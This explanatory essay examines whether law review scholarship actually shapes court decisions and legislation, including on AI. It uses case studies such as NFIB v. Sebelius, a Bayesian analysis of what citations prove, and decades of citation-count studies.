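# Does Academic Legal Scholarship Shape Law on AI and Other Emerging Technologies?

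## Legal scholarship, lawmakers and the claim to be tested

Legal scholarship is the body of articles, books and reports in which academics explain the law, criticise it or propose changes to it. Law professors write most of it, and in the United States most of their articles appear in law reviews, journals that students usually edit. Many of those articles now deal with questions about artificial intelligence, such as who should pay when an autonomous system injures someone, or what a developer should have to disclose before releasing a powerful model. The scholars usually propose a rule and tend to hope that a court, regulator or legislature will adopt it.

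Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the more general question of whether this kind of writing changes the law, which American judges and professors have argued over for more than thirty years. An article influenced the law if, without it, the law would have turned out differently or taken longer to reach the same result. Showing this is much harder than finding a citation, or a resemblance between an article and a statute.

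### What law professors write, and how it gets into print

Biologists aren't expected to end a paper with a draft statute, but a law professor who doesn't propose a solution may puzzle a journal's editors. Law review articles are divided into numbered parts, and *The Part IV Problem in Legal Scholarship*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes a default expectation, across nearly all methods, that an article will have a Part IV, where the author usually proposes a solution.

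West and Citron argue in *On Legal Scholarship* that much legal scholarship is normative, meaning that it argues for what the law should be as well as describing what it is. They trace this to law schools belonging both to universities, which exist to pursue knowledge, and to a profession committed to justice. Some normative work is doctrinal and argues for the best reading of an unclear area of existing law, for instance that harassment at work counts as sex discrimination under a statute that never mentions harassment. Other work is reformist and calls for a new statute or regulation. West and Citron's example is the argument that the law should punish people who post intimate images of others without consent, because it already punishes video voyeurs and the two harms are alike. They think the reformist share has grown as legislatures, over the last century, took over from judges as the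 main makers of law. A third body of work doesn't aim at reform and studies law through history, economics, philosophy or social theory.

Articles that mix claims about what the law is with claims about what it should be are hard to use. Kolber (2020), in *How to Fix Legal Scholarmush*, points out that when a scholar writes that a judge "should" convict, readers often cannot tell whether the scholar means that current law requires it or that morality does. The difference matters because a trial judge can act on the claim that existing law already requires a result, while a claim that the law ought to be different is mostly a matter for a legislature.

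Unlike authors in the sciences, legal scholars send one manuscript to many law reviews at once, mostly in two seasons that begin around the first of February and the first of August. When one review makes an offer, the author often asks preferred reviews to decide before the offer expires. Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026) counts 747 law reviews on the company's submission platform. In 2025 these reviews sent fourteen rejections for every acceptance, and the median article was 21,656 words long. This is a ratio of decisions rather than articles, so a manuscript can be rejected many times and still be published.

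Student editors choose the articles. Caleb Rogers, editor-in-chief of the Washington University Law Review, described the process in WashU's *Leading the Law Review*: a committee of seven reads the shortlisted articles without the authors' names, discusses them and votes. The editors know they lack expertise in many of the subjects, so they accept only articles that seem sound as submitted and focus on checking sources and citations. A few leading reviews do more. Stanford Law Review promises on its *Article Submissions* page that articles will be read anonymously until the final vote and undergo a form of peer review fast enough for the submission season. Still, a regulator reading a law review article usually cannot assume that a specialist vetted the argument before publication.

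### What courts, agencies and legislatures can do with an argument

Courts have the least freedom because they must follow binding precedent, which means the earlier decisions of the courts above them and, in the federal appeals courts, those of their own earlier panels. Law review articles are persuasive authority, which a judge may follow or ignore. In *Who Gives a Hoot About Legal Scholarship?* (2000), a lecture he gave as a federal appeals judge, Kozinski explained that even if an article convinced him that he had decided a case wrongly, his opinion would remain the law of his circuit and he would have to repeat the mistake in an identical case. Wood, in *Legal Scholarship for Judges* (2015), written when she was chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, made the related point that scholarship has more to offer the highest courts, which can change the rules that lower courts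 must apply.

Academic criticism of a settled rule can still succeed in a higher court, and Kozinski gave an example from his own court. A federal statute lets a panel of judges send related lawsuits to a single district judge for the stages before trial. For more than two decades, the district judges who received these cases had been keeping them for trial as well. Every court to consider the practice had approved it, while academic commentators kept writing that the statute did not allow it. Kozinski sided with the commentators in a dissent. Charles Alan Wright, a leading scholar of federal procedure, then filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the professors. Kozinski doubted that the Court would have taken the case if academics had stopped writing about the issue. He may be right, but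 he was hardly neutral, and the plain wording of the statute explains much of the result.

Much of what reaches a judge passes through law clerks, usually recent law graduates who work in a judge's chambers for a year or two. Clerks write a very large share of first drafts, according to Wood, and they propose the citations. She distinguished citations to articles that the judge read and found useful from what she called "filler", but admitted that she had no way for an outsider to tell them apart. Kozinski said he had told his clerks to cite academic work wherever possible, because the authors would then read his opinions and cite him back. So a footnote to an article may only support a conclusion the judge had already reached. But clerks also bring in ideas they learned from their professors and casebooks. *Justice Kennedy Gives Shoutout to Legal Bloggers* (Blackman, 2013) reported that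 Justice Anthony Kennedy had his clerks read professors' blog posts about cases the Supreme Court had agreed to hear.

A scholar can put an argument directly to a court by filing an amicus brief. Paul Cassell, a law professor, spent much of the 1990s arguing that a neglected 1968 statute had replaced the rule of *Miranda v. Arizona*, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them. The government refused to rely on the statute, but Cassell raised it in an amicus brief for a conservative legal foundation. The appeals court accepted the argument, and the Supreme Court invited him to argue the point in person. Before the ruling, Kozinski called this a monumental achievement whatever the outcome. The Supreme Court rejected Cassell's argument by seven votes to two in June 2000.

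Under the notice-and-comment procedure, which dates to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. A professor who files a comment therefore has a claim to an answer, whereas judges and legislators have no duty to respond to an article. But a comment proposing an entirely new scheme usually comes too late, because an agency can do only what a statute empowers it to do, and courts expect the final rule to grow logically out of the proposal. Agencies make the larger choices earlier, while staff are drafting, so an article may have more influence if drafters read it then than if it is submitted as a comment.

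Legislatures have the most freedom to act on a scholar's argument, because only the constitution and, for states, federal law limit the rules they may adopt. But legislators don't have to respond to scholars. A proposal needs a member willing to introduce it as a bill. A committee can then hold hearings on it, rewrite it or never schedule it, which is how most bills die. A bill that gets out of committee can be amended in both chambers, and the governor or president may refuse to sign it. Scholars can testify, brief staff and supply draft text. In TeachPrivacy's *Legal Scholarship*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove doubted that members of Congress read law reviews but thought their staffers would look through a relevant article.

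Kozinski credited professors with two such statutes. George Pring and Penelope Canan coined the term SLAPP, for lawsuits that companies and others bring to silence their critics, and proposed that courts dismiss such suits early. California passed a law to that effect in 1992, and other states followed. When the California Assembly reviewed its law in 1998, it asked Pring and Canan for improvements. Kozinski's second example is weaker. In 1990 Candace Kovacic-Fleischer published an article urging Congress to undo a Supreme Court decision that had made job discrimination harder to prove, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 did so. Kozinski said that Congress relied on the article. But civil rights organisations were campaigning for the same reversal, and Congress had already passed a similar bill in 1990, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed. Congress would probably have passed the 1991 Act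 without the article, though the article may have influenced its wording.

### The quarrel over whether any of this matters

Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge in Washington and former law professor, began the modern round of complaints about legal scholarship. Edwards (1992), in *The Growing Disjunction Between Legal Education and the Legal Profession*, argued that law schools were neglecting their main job, professional training and scholarship useful to the profession, and that society would suffer for it. He still held this view two decades later. Michael Dorf partly disagreed with him in *Judge Harry Edwards Is Still Unimpressed With Legal Scholarship* (2014), published on Dorf on Law. Dorf shared Edwards's interest in questions that arise in legal practice and saw some merit in one version of his argument, but never shared his hostility to work that borrows from other disciplines.

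Chief Justice John Roberts gave the complaint its most famous form. In 2010, as Blackman (2010), in *Contrary to Chief Justice Roberts’ Objections*, noted, he was reported as saying that law review articles were not "particularly helpful for practitioners and judges". By the following May, according to Frost, in *Academic round-up*, the New York Times had him calling legal scholarship "largely of no use or interest" to practising lawyers. Then, at a judicial conference that summer, he said that the first article in any law review was likely to concern Immanuel Kant's influence on evidence law in eighteenth-century Bulgaria. American Constitution Society's *Law Prof. Ifill Challenges Chief Justice Roberts’ Take on Academic Scholarship* (2011) quotes the remarks, in which Roberts also endorsed Edwards's view, together with a reply from Sherrilyn Ifill, a law professor at Maryland. Ifill answered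 that most articles do deal with current doctrine, and offered her own 2002 article on when Supreme Court justices should withdraw from cases. (Wood's only quibble with the joke was that Bulgaria was not an independent state at the time.)

West and Citron think the critics object to theoretical and interdisciplinary work but condemn all legal scholarship because of it. That seems largely right about Roberts, whose example parodies such an article. But their point only partly defends AI law professors, because a practical reform proposal can still go unread.

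Other defenders say that scholarship's influence is real but uncredited. Solove noted that courts are casual about citing what they use and often copy passages from the parties' briefs without saying so. West and Citron add that ideas travel through students who later become clerks, judges and legislators. Schwartz and Petherbridge also found, in *The Use of Legal Scholarship by the Federal Courts of Appeals*, that citations rose markedly over 59 years, which does not fit a simple story of decline. But the claim of uncredited influence is nearly impossible to disprove. If a missing citation does not count against influence, and a citation may be filler, published opinions are very weak evidence either way. Wood, who believed in this invisible role, conceded that it was "more difficult if not impossible to evaluate".

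Solove also argued that the critics are impatient. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published *The Right to Privacy*, which urged courts to let people sue over intrusions into their private lives. Ten years later, no court or legislature had adopted the idea. New York's highest court rejected it in 1902, the state's legislature responded with a privacy statute, and other states came to accept the idea over the next several decades, so the whole process took about fifty years. The example is fair, but this is perhaps the most successful law review article ever written. Kozinski, a self-described fan of legal scholarship, accepted that many other articles make no difference. He argued that legal scholarship succeeds as a whole if enough articles matter. That may justify paying for law professors, but it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to write a particular article.

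A newer worry is that judges may want articles that support results they have already chosen. Heavy citation would then be a sign of demand for such articles rather than evidence that they persuade. Above the Law's *Chief Justice Roberts Used To Make Fun Of Law Reviews* (2025), for example, picked up a New Republic report on conservative scholars and former clerks who write articles for courts to cite in narrowing birthright citizenship.

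### Five links from article to rule

An author who expects an article to change the law has a theory of change, though usually an unstated one. The theory is a chain of five steps that should lead from the argument to a legal rule.

1. Someone with a say in the law notices the argument, by reading it or by hearing it from a clerk, a staffer, a lobbyist or an old professor.
2. The argument persuades that person, or at least proves useful to someone who wants the same result for other reasons.
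3. An occasion to act arises, such as a lawsuit that raises the point, a rulemaking or a bill that is moving.
4. The proposal survives bargaining with enough of its content left to make a difference.
5. The rule stays in force. A higher court may overturn it, a legislature may repeal it, or Congress may override a state's version.

The argument can come before or after the occasion to use it. A legislator who needs a bill after a scandal looks for an argument to support it. Cassell already had an argument and created the occasion with his brief, but he failed to persuade the judges who made the final decision. Judges also bargain with one another. In 1996 Kozinski cited two law review articles in a footnote suggesting that the Second Amendment protects a personal right to armed self-defence, and his two colleagues on the panel disowned the footnote.

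The chain is mostly useful as a check on optimism. If, purely for illustration, a proposal had an even chance at each link once it had cleared the previous ones, its chance of becoming a lasting rule would be about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and they surely differ between a technical fix that no one opposes and a new liability regime for a whole industry. An author can also improve the chances at several links, for example by briefing staff or timing the work to a rulemaking.

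### Why new technology might be different

People who expect scholars to have more influence than usual on the law of emerging technology point first to the lack of precedent. Kozinski explained that judges dislike writing an opinion with nothing to cite, so when no court has ruled they turn to law reviews for evidence that someone who knows the law agrees with them. His example was again the right to bear arms, an old text on which courts had said little. In 1999 a federal trial judge in Texas threw out a gun charge in an opinion that cited almost nothing but law review articles. Early scholarship may also matter because later courts tend to follow the first opinion in a new area, which can settle the law there for years.

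The same episode shows the limits of this point. A couple of months later, another Texas judge reviewed the same literature, praised it, and ruled the other way because most earlier decisions had gone that way. AI also has more relevant precedent than it appears to. A court hearing an injured plaintiff's claim can draw on a century of product liability and negligence cases, and the judge may find those sufficient.

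The second reason is that governments know little about the technology. Congress closed its own advisory body on technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. A legislator's aide with a week to understand AI has good reason to welcome a clear article. However, the aide lacks engineering knowledge at least as much as legal knowledge, and the companies that build the systems have far more of it than any law school. They also have money at stake. A proposal about maritime cargo or court procedure may pass because few people care, but a bill that could cost large developers a lot of money attracts lobbyists at every stage.

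Legal scholarship can also be slow. Rogers put his journal's editing time at four months and admitted that a timely piece can be stale by the time it appears. That delay matters less than it used to, because authors commonly post drafts online long before publication. Kennedy liked the blogs because professors had something up within 72 hours of a decision. The wait after publication is longer. West and Citron say that theoretical work "plays a long game", and the right to privacy needed half a century. A proposal about who should bear the cost of an accident could still make sense after that long, but one that depends on how the current generation of AI models is built probably would not.

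## How to tell whether an article changed the law

Crediting a particular article with a change in the law is a claim about cause and effect, and a sceptical reader can test it. The test has five parts: saying what would have happened without the article, checking the dates, looking for wording or structure that could only have come from the article, finding out how the argument reached the people who decided, and listing whatever else could have produced the same law. A 2012 Supreme Court decision is a good example to test, because two professors published their claim of influence within days and much of the paper trail is public.

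### Testing a claim about the health insurance tax

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment to the Internal Revenue Service. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, five justices found that Congress's power to regulate commerce did not cover this requirement, but Chief Justice Roberts and four other justices upheld the payment as a tax. Eleven days later, the law professors Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel suggested in *Online ACA symposium* that Roberts might have drawn on their work. Their paper, *Not the Power to Destroy*, proposed that courts should treat a payment as a tax, whatever Congress calls it, if Congress could reasonably expect it to discourage some conduct without preventing it, and therefore to raise revenue. Under this test, a $70,000 charge for going without insurance would be a penalty, because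 nearly everyone would buy insurance and the government would collect almost nothing.

The claim that the paper influenced Roberts could mean that without it he would have voted to strike the requirement down, upheld it under a different definition of a tax, or only written an opinion with fewer references. Cooter and Siegel claimed that their theory may have informed his analysis, which is vaguer than any of these. It helps to choose one version before looking at the evidence, because people easily mistake proof that a judge borrowed a reference for proof that an article decided the case.

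The dates are consistent with the claim. Cooter and Siegel posted the paper on 23 January 2012, and *In Defense of the Chief Justice's Execution of His Responsibilities* (Siegel 2019) adds that they first discussed it on the law blog Balkinization on 19 March. It compares this timing with a report in Joan Biskupic's biography of Roberts that the Chief Justice turned to the taxing power in mid-April. The Virginia Law Review printed the paper only after the ruling, so anyone who checked only the journal's date would have wrongly rejected the claim. The relevant date is the first on which a decision-maker could have read the argument. Passing this check proves little, though, because it is what political scientists call a hoop test. Failing it rules out an explanation, but many false explanations pass.

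Shared wording is more informative, as long as it is rare. Roberts wrote that taxes meant to influence conduct were nothing new, citing page 22 of W. Elliot Brownlee's history of federal taxation and quoting a line from Joseph Story's 1833 commentaries on the Constitution. Cooter and Siegel had cited the same page and quoted the same line on the same point. They also noted that Roberts used the phrase in their title, but that is weaker evidence because the phrase comes from a 1928 dissent by Oliver Wendell Holmes, and many constitutional lawyers would think of it in a tax case. Two people are much less likely to independently cite the same page of the same tax history. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programmes, calls this kind of evidence a smoking gun. Finding it strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find it only weakens the explanation. A fair comparison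 also records differences. Roberts, unlike Cooter and Siegel, thought it relevant that the IRS would collect the payment. They counted a charge that rose for repeated conduct as a mark of a penalty, but Roberts did not discuss whether this charge did.

A match between a paper and an opinion doesn't show how the material reached the court. The most obvious route is a brief, but the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, filed in March 2012, lists neither Brownlee nor Story's commentaries nor Cooter and Siegel among its authorities. It does list another professor's paper dated 30 January, so the government's lawyers were reading academic drafts that were only weeks old. Ruling out briefs would mean searching the rest, including more than a hundred that outsiders filed. If none of them has the two references together, the most likely explanation is that Roberts or a clerk read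 the paper. Someone who worked on the opinion could confirm this, but Cooter and Siegel offered no such account, and clerks owe their judges confidentiality. Legislatures leave more evidence, in hearing testimony, successive drafts of a bill and sponsors' statements. The sponsor of California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, publicly credited an expert report that the governor had commissioned.

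Other possible causes weaken the claim most. Cushman (2014), in *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power*, examined the briefs and the precedents. The government had to distinguish the insurance payment from a tax on firms using child labour, which the Court had struck down in 1922. It argued in its reply brief that the payment varied with income and the number of months uninsured, that it did not depend on whether a person had knowingly broken a rule, and that only the IRS would enforce it. Cushman concludes that these distinctions proved critical. A trade union's amicus brief stressed similar features. The government had also been defending the payment as a tax in the lower courts since at least January 2011, a year before the paper went online. Roberts's concern about crushing charges has an older source in the 1922 opinion, which called the child labour tax prohibitory.

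Some facts support the view that Cooter and Siegel's paper had influence. No lower federal court had upheld the requirement as a tax, the parties gave the question little space, and to the professors' knowledge no brief on the taxing power had stressed a limit on coercive charges. So the paper quite probably reached Roberts's chambers and supplied two references, and it may have sharpened his account of where a tax becomes a penalty. But he could have reached the same result using the government's brief and the old cases, and the parallels between the paper and his opinion are not evidence that it changed his vote.

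An article's path to the Court is easier to trace on the challengers' side of the same litigation. The Department of Justice complained that the private challengers relied heavily on a 1993 article by Gary Lawson and Patricia Granger, who read the word "proper", in the clause that lets Congress pass "necessary and proper" laws, as a limit on Congress. Roberts agreed with the challengers that the insurance requirement was not proper in this sense. But the challengers would have used almost any argument that narrowed Congress's power, and the Supreme Court had already cited the article with approval in 1997, so whatever influence it had probably came before this litigation.

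### How much a citation proves

A citation in Roberts's opinion would have strengthened Cooter and Siegel's case, though by less than most authors assume. It would have shown that someone in his chambers knew of the paper, but it might still have been what Wood called filler. A citation that a judge or clerk adds to back a conclusion already reached looks the same as a citation to an article that changed the judge's mind. Blackman (2011), in *Judges Cite Law Review Articles*, asked whether anyone could imagine a judge labouring over a hard case, reading an article and shouting "Eureka!" He offered the alternative of a judge who decides first and then sends the clerks to find articles that agree.

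Blackman was responding to a study by Petherbridge and Schwartz, who found that the Supreme Court uses scholarship disproportionately in important or difficult cases. That pattern fits either account, because in a hard case a judge may want help deciding and there is also little precedent to cite. The study also found a modest recent decline in citations. Michael Dorf suggested on Dorf on Law that more conservative justices might be looking elsewhere for material that suits them.

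Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can help a reader estimate how much a citation should change their view of whether an article made a difference. It requires the probability that the article made a difference, estimated before looking for a citation (the prior), and the rates at which courts cite articles that did and did not make a difference. Nobody has good measurements of these, so all the figures here are illustrative. This example uses a prior of 10 per cent, which is probably generous for an ordinary article; even Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy in defence of legal scholarship, accepted that most articles will not change the law. It also assumes that courts cite 60 per cent of articles that mattered and 20 per cent of those that did not.

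In 1,000 such cases the article matters in 100, and 60 of those have a citation. It makes no difference in the other 900, and 180 of those have a citation anyway. That makes 240 citations, of which 60 go with real influence:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

One citation therefore raises the probability from 10 to 25 per cent, so the article still probably made no difference. Other inputs give quite different answers.

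| Prior | Chance of a citation if the article mattered | Chance of a citation if it did not | Probability after a citation | Probability after no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 1% | 60% | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |
| 10% | 25% | 20% | 12% | 9% |

The third column depends a good deal on which judge is writing. Wood counted a year of her own court's opinions and found that Richard Posner referred to articles in 31 proceedings and Michael Kanne in one. A citation from a judge who rarely cites articles belongs nearer to the 5 per cent row, although Kanne may just have had less interesting cases. A second citation would raise 25 per cent to 50 only if it were independent of the first, and later opinions often copy references from earlier ones.

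The same arithmetic explains why the Brownlee page is better evidence than an ordinary citation. If a match that odd turned up in 30 per cent of the cases where a judge's chambers had used a paper, and in 1 per cent of those where they had not, it would raise the probability that Roberts or a clerk used the paper from 10 per cent to 77 per cent. The probability that the paper changed his mind would be lower, because a clerk who took references from it after the vote would have left the same match.

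### What other methods can show

Citation counts take little effort and can cover thousands of opinions, so they suit questions about trends, such as whether one court uses scholarship more than another. But they miss any use of an article that the opinion doesn't cite. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) deals with the same gap in French court decisions, where a keyword search finds rulings that name an article of the Civil Code but misses those that apply its rule in other words. The researchers had three legal experts label passages and tested whether software could find the unnamed uses. It is difficult to tell real legal reasoning from similar language, and as the title implies, the experts did not always agree. Unnamed use of a law review article is even harder to spot, because a law review article runs to dozens of pages and mixes its author's ideas with other people's, while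 an article of the Civil Code is short and fixed.

Comparing texts can reveal copied wording, but it helps little when only the idea is the same. Long passages shared by a professor's model bill and a statute are hard to explain without copying, and the dates usually show who copied whom, unless both took the language from an earlier bill.

Asking decision-makers can reveal articles they read but didn't cite, and Wood thought a good survey of judges would be necessary to track such reading. But people forget where they got an idea, and a judge may not know what a clerk had read. Some also have a public position to maintain. For example, according to the study Blackman discussed, Roberts had said he had trouble remembering the last law review article he read. A survey probably works best when the staff who wrote the draft are asked narrow questions soon after the event.

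The insurance case required process tracing, which means reconstructing one decision from documents, dates and testimony while testing several explanations against each other. The political scientist James Mahoney describes tests that help establish that an initial event happened, that the outcome happened, and that one caused the other. For legal scholarship, the causal link is nearly always the hard part to establish. Process tracing is the only one of these methods that directly examines a single article's influence, but its findings may not hold for any other article. BetterEvaluation also warns that evidence strong enough both to confirm one explanation and to rule out the rest is rarely available.

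A researcher can also compare the same judges before and after an exposure to academic ideas. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026) did this with federal judges who took an economics course. The comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between judges, such as party or temperament, but not of other changes that happened at about the same time, so the design also needs judges who took the course at other times or not at all. Randomised experiments deal with that problem by assigning the exposure at random, as *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues 2024) did with Wikipedia articles on Irish cases. These designs give the best evidence that exposure changes decisions on average, but they cannot show whether a particular article changed a particular ruling. They also fit legislation badly, because a legislature passes a given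 statute only once.

### Influence that leaves no citation

Solove and Wood are surely right that some influence goes uncredited, but some of that influence leaves traces. If a brief cites an article and the court adopts that passage without the citation, anyone can compare the three texts. Clerks' law schools and dates of service are often public, so a researcher could check whether judges began to use a professor's distinctive argument after hiring that professor's students. Some justices' files, including drafts and clerks' memos, open to researchers years after the decisions. Public-records requests to legislatures and agencies sometimes turn up emails in which staff shared an article. Ash and colleagues looked for the effect of the course in the judges' language and rulings, so they did not need citations.

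A claim that an article influenced the law is untestable if its defender will not say what would count against it. Someone who argues that a professor's ideas were "in the air" has not specified how the ideas reached the law, who read them or when, so a missing citation, a brief that doesn't mention them or a judge's denial cannot refute the claim. The last row of the table shows the problem with this defence. If influential articles are cited hardly more often than others, whether an article is cited barely changes the probability that it was influential. That probability then stays close to the prior, which is low for most articles. Wood's working hypothesis, that the most influential academic work will show up in opinions, can at least be checked.

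### Common errors

People who study only successes will conclude that scholarship is powerful. The right to privacy and anti-SLAPP laws come up so often because those proposals worked, while articles from the same years that proposed something else are left out. A better sample starts with a set of articles, such as everything published on a subject over five years, and traces what happened to each one. It should include articles on both sides of a question. Professors had written for and against the insurance requirement, so some article would have anticipated the Court's ruling either way.

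Authors' own accounts of their influence can also mislead, even when the authors are honest. Cooter and Siegel were unusually careful in pointing out that Roberts did not cite them and might have reached the same conclusions independently. But they knew their own paper far better than everything else Roberts had read, so they could more easily spot its parallels with his opinion than those of other possible sources. Solove reports that *Understanding Privacy*, one of his most theoretical books, drew the most positive feedback from practitioners, many of them chief privacy officers. That is decent evidence that they read it, though people who disliked or ignored the book had less reason to write to him. Legislators' accounts also need some discounting, because crediting a professor can make a bill look less partisan. All these accounts are most useful as leads that a researcher can check against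 the documents.

Finally, an article published before a law did not necessarily cause it. Scholars tend to write about problems already on the agenda, and Cooter and Siegel were writing about a dispute already in the courts. An article urging AI developers to report safety incidents may appear a year before a statute requiring such reports because the professor and the legislator had both read the same draft bill. A researcher can check by searching for the proposal in earlier bills, agency reports, industry standards and the laws of other countries. If the proposal appeared there first, the article was not its source, though it may have passed the idea on or improved its wording.

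## How often courts cite scholarship, and how much an author's standing counts

Between 1950 and 2008, the federal appeals courts cited law reviews in about one in thirteen reported opinions. The Supreme Court has recently cited them in about one in three. A citation is weak evidence that an article changed a decision, but the counts help show which courts consult scholarship, whether they are citing it more often, and whose work they cite.

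### The decline of the 1980s and 1990s

Court citations to the leading law reviews fell steeply towards the end of the twentieth century. In *The Declining Use of Legal Scholarship by Courts*, McClintock (1998) searched Westlaw for citations to forty of these journals in 1975–76, 1985–86 and 1995–96. Over the twenty years, citations fell by 58.6 per cent in the Supreme Court, 56 per cent in the federal appeals courts, 46.8 per cent in the state supreme courts and 24.8 per cent in the federal trial courts. McClintock miscalculated the overall fall as 47.35 per cent. In *The Law Review Is Dead; Long Live the Law Review*, two law students, Pierce and Reuben (2010), corrected this to 43.65 per cent, based on the totals of 7,131 and 4,018 citations. The corrected figure still supports McClintock's argument, and Sirico also found a continuing decline in the Supreme Court's citations from 1971 to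 1999.

About a third of the decline in citations came from the Harvard Law Review, which courts cited 1,513 times in McClintock's first period and 513 times in the last. Pierce and Reuben suspected that judges were spreading their citations over more journals, since 137 new specialised ones had appeared in the first eight years of the 1990s. They repeated McClintock's search for 2005–06 and found that citations to the same forty reviews had dropped by 61 per cent since 1985–86. Then they searched for any journal with "L. Rev." or "L.J." in its abbreviation and calculated the share of cases that cited one. For the Supreme Court, that share rose from 12.9 per cent in 1960–64 to 31.4 per cent in 2005–09.

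Both of their searches probably had faults. The search for the forty reviews found no Supreme Court citations to the Harvard Law Review in 2005–06, and only two by the appeals courts, which had cited it 104 times ten years earlier. Courts cite that journal more than any other, so these counts are hard to believe, and the 61 per cent figure is probably too high.

The broader search has a less obvious fault, which Schwartz and Petherbridge discovered. Westlaw had removed the spaces from many citations, mostly in opinions from before about 1997, so a search for "L. Rev." misses a citation printed as "Harv.L.Rev." In an early draft, they reported that citations rose over the last twenty years of their data, but the rise disappeared when they fixed the search. Pierce and Reuben searched for the shared abbreviations, so they probably missed many early citations and overstated the increase. Their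 own figures for 1960–64 also suggest this, since they found more Supreme Court cases citing only an "L.J." than citing only an "L. Rev.", although Harvard, Columbia and most other leading journals are law reviews.

Their result on questions of first impression matters more for new technology. Judges use "first impression" for a question that no binding precedent answers. In most periods, between 9 and 14 per cent of appeals court opinions containing those words cited scholarship, compared with between 3 and 6 per cent of all appeals court opinions. Most of these opinions still cited none, but the higher rate fits Kozinski's account of judges who turn to professors when they have no cases to cite.

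### Which appeals judges cite scholarship

Schwartz and Petherbridge made the most careful of the large counts. They added journal names to their search until more names produced few new results, then checked a sample by hand. Of 296,098 reported opinions of the federal appeals courts, 22,479 cited at least one article, or 7.6 per cent. The share climbed until the late 1970s or early 1980s, fell for seven or eight years, and then stayed level from about 1990 to 2008, much higher than in the 1950s. So McClintock started counting close to the peak, which explains part of the decline McClintock found.

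For 1990 to 2008, they also tested which factors correlated with how often courts cited articles. Courts cited fewer articles when each judge had more opinions to write, which was the strongest association, and when they heard more criminal appeals. They cited more when they decided more constitutional questions, and more conservative courts cited fewer. These are correlations across courts and years, so they cannot show that a lighter caseload would lead a particular judge to consult law reviews, although judges say they lack the time.

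Individual judges differ greatly in how often they cite scholarship. About 14 per cent of the judges made half of the citations. The median judge made 13 over those nineteen years, while the three who cited most, Richard Posner, Frank Easterbrook and Edward Becker, made 528, 355 and 346. Several others near the top had been professors before they became judges. An author can't choose which judges hear a case, so whether an appeals court cites an article on, say, liability for autonomous vehicles depends a good deal on luck.

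### The Supreme Court's recent turn to law reviews

Brent Newton, then a lawyer at the US Sentencing Commission, examined Supreme Court justices' citations of law reviews from 2001 to 2011. The Faculty Lounge's *Newton on Recent Supreme Court Citations of Law Reviews* (2012) quotes his observation that most of the justices had once been full-time law professors. Even so, only 20.2 per cent of their 1,961 opinions cited a law review, and the average was 0.52 articles per opinion. Newton described this as significantly lower than in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Schwartz and Petherbridge's *An Empirical Assessment of the Supreme Court’s Use of Legal Scholarship* covered 1949 to 2009 and, according to Frost, concluded that legal scholarship is not useless.

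The decline that Newton described has since reversed. In *An unexpected shift to the right*, Newton and a student, May Hennessy, repeated the study in 2025 for the eleven terms from October 2013 to June 2024. They expected a further fall but found that 34 per cent of 1,441 opinions cited an article and that the average had risen to one article per opinion. Conservative justices, who had cited scholarship least in the earlier period, made 72.5 per cent of the citations. They also held five or six of the nine seats for most of those years, which explains much of that figure. The change within individual justices is more informative. Clarence Thomas, for example, cited an article in 13.3 per cent of his opinions in the first period and 43.9 per cent in the second.

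*The U.S. Supreme Court's Increasing Use of Legal Scholarship* (Burnworth, 2026) provides the most detailed count for the years since John Roberts became Chief Justice, covering 3,002 opinions in 1,282 cases from 2005 through the 2023 term. (A term begins in October and is named after that year.) The justices cited scholarship 13 times in the 2008 term, 176 times in the 2017 term and a peak of 199 times in the 2022 term. The share of opinions with at least one citation rose from 5 per cent in the 2008 term to 17.4 per cent in 2014 and 33.3 per cent in 2020, while the Court decided fewer and fewer cases. Dissents cited scholarship most often, in 20.9 per cent of cases on average, followed by majority opinions at 17.2 per cent and concurrences at 15 per cent.

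Burnworth gives 1,498 as the number of opinions that cite scholarship, but it is almost certainly the number of citations. The average share of opinions citing scholarship was 17.3 per cent, which would be about 520 of the 3,002 opinions. An average of 75 citations a term over nineteen or twenty terms comes to between 1,425 and 1,500.

| Count | Period | Share citing scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Pierce and Reuben, cases | 2005–2009 | 31.4% |
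| Newton, opinions | 2001–2011 | 20.2% |
| Newton, opinions | 2013–2024 | 34.0% |
| Burnworth, opinions | 2005–2023 terms | 17.3% on average, from 5% to 33.3% |
| Burnworth, cases | 2005–2023 terms | 30% (388 of 1,282) |

All the counts show the Court citing more scholarship now than around 2010, but the size of the increase varies widely. Newton's averages work out to about 93 articles a year for 2001 to 2011 and 131 a term for 2013 to 2024. Burnworth found 13 citations in the 2008 term and about as many in the terms around it. The two periods overlap only partly, but a gap that wide suggests that Burnworth's automated search missed many early citations. Pierce and Reuben's figure for 2005–09 is also far higher than Burnworth's early terms imply, though their search may have caught some false matches. Newton's finding that articles per opinion doubled is probably closer to the truth than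 a fifteenfold rise in citations, which compares the lowest term with the highest.

Neil Gorsuch joined the Court in 2017 and cites scholarship in a larger share of opinions than any other justice. Burnworth suggests that he may have started the practice and that colleagues may have copied him. The timing of his arrival fits the jump in the number of citations, but it fits less well with the share of opinions citing scholarship, which had been rising since the 2014 term. Newton offers two other possible explanations. The number of conservative scholars publishing in law reviews, including former clerks, has grown, and the conservative justices may want articles to support overruling precedents. Both are plausible, and either could be true even if the articles changed no justice's mind.

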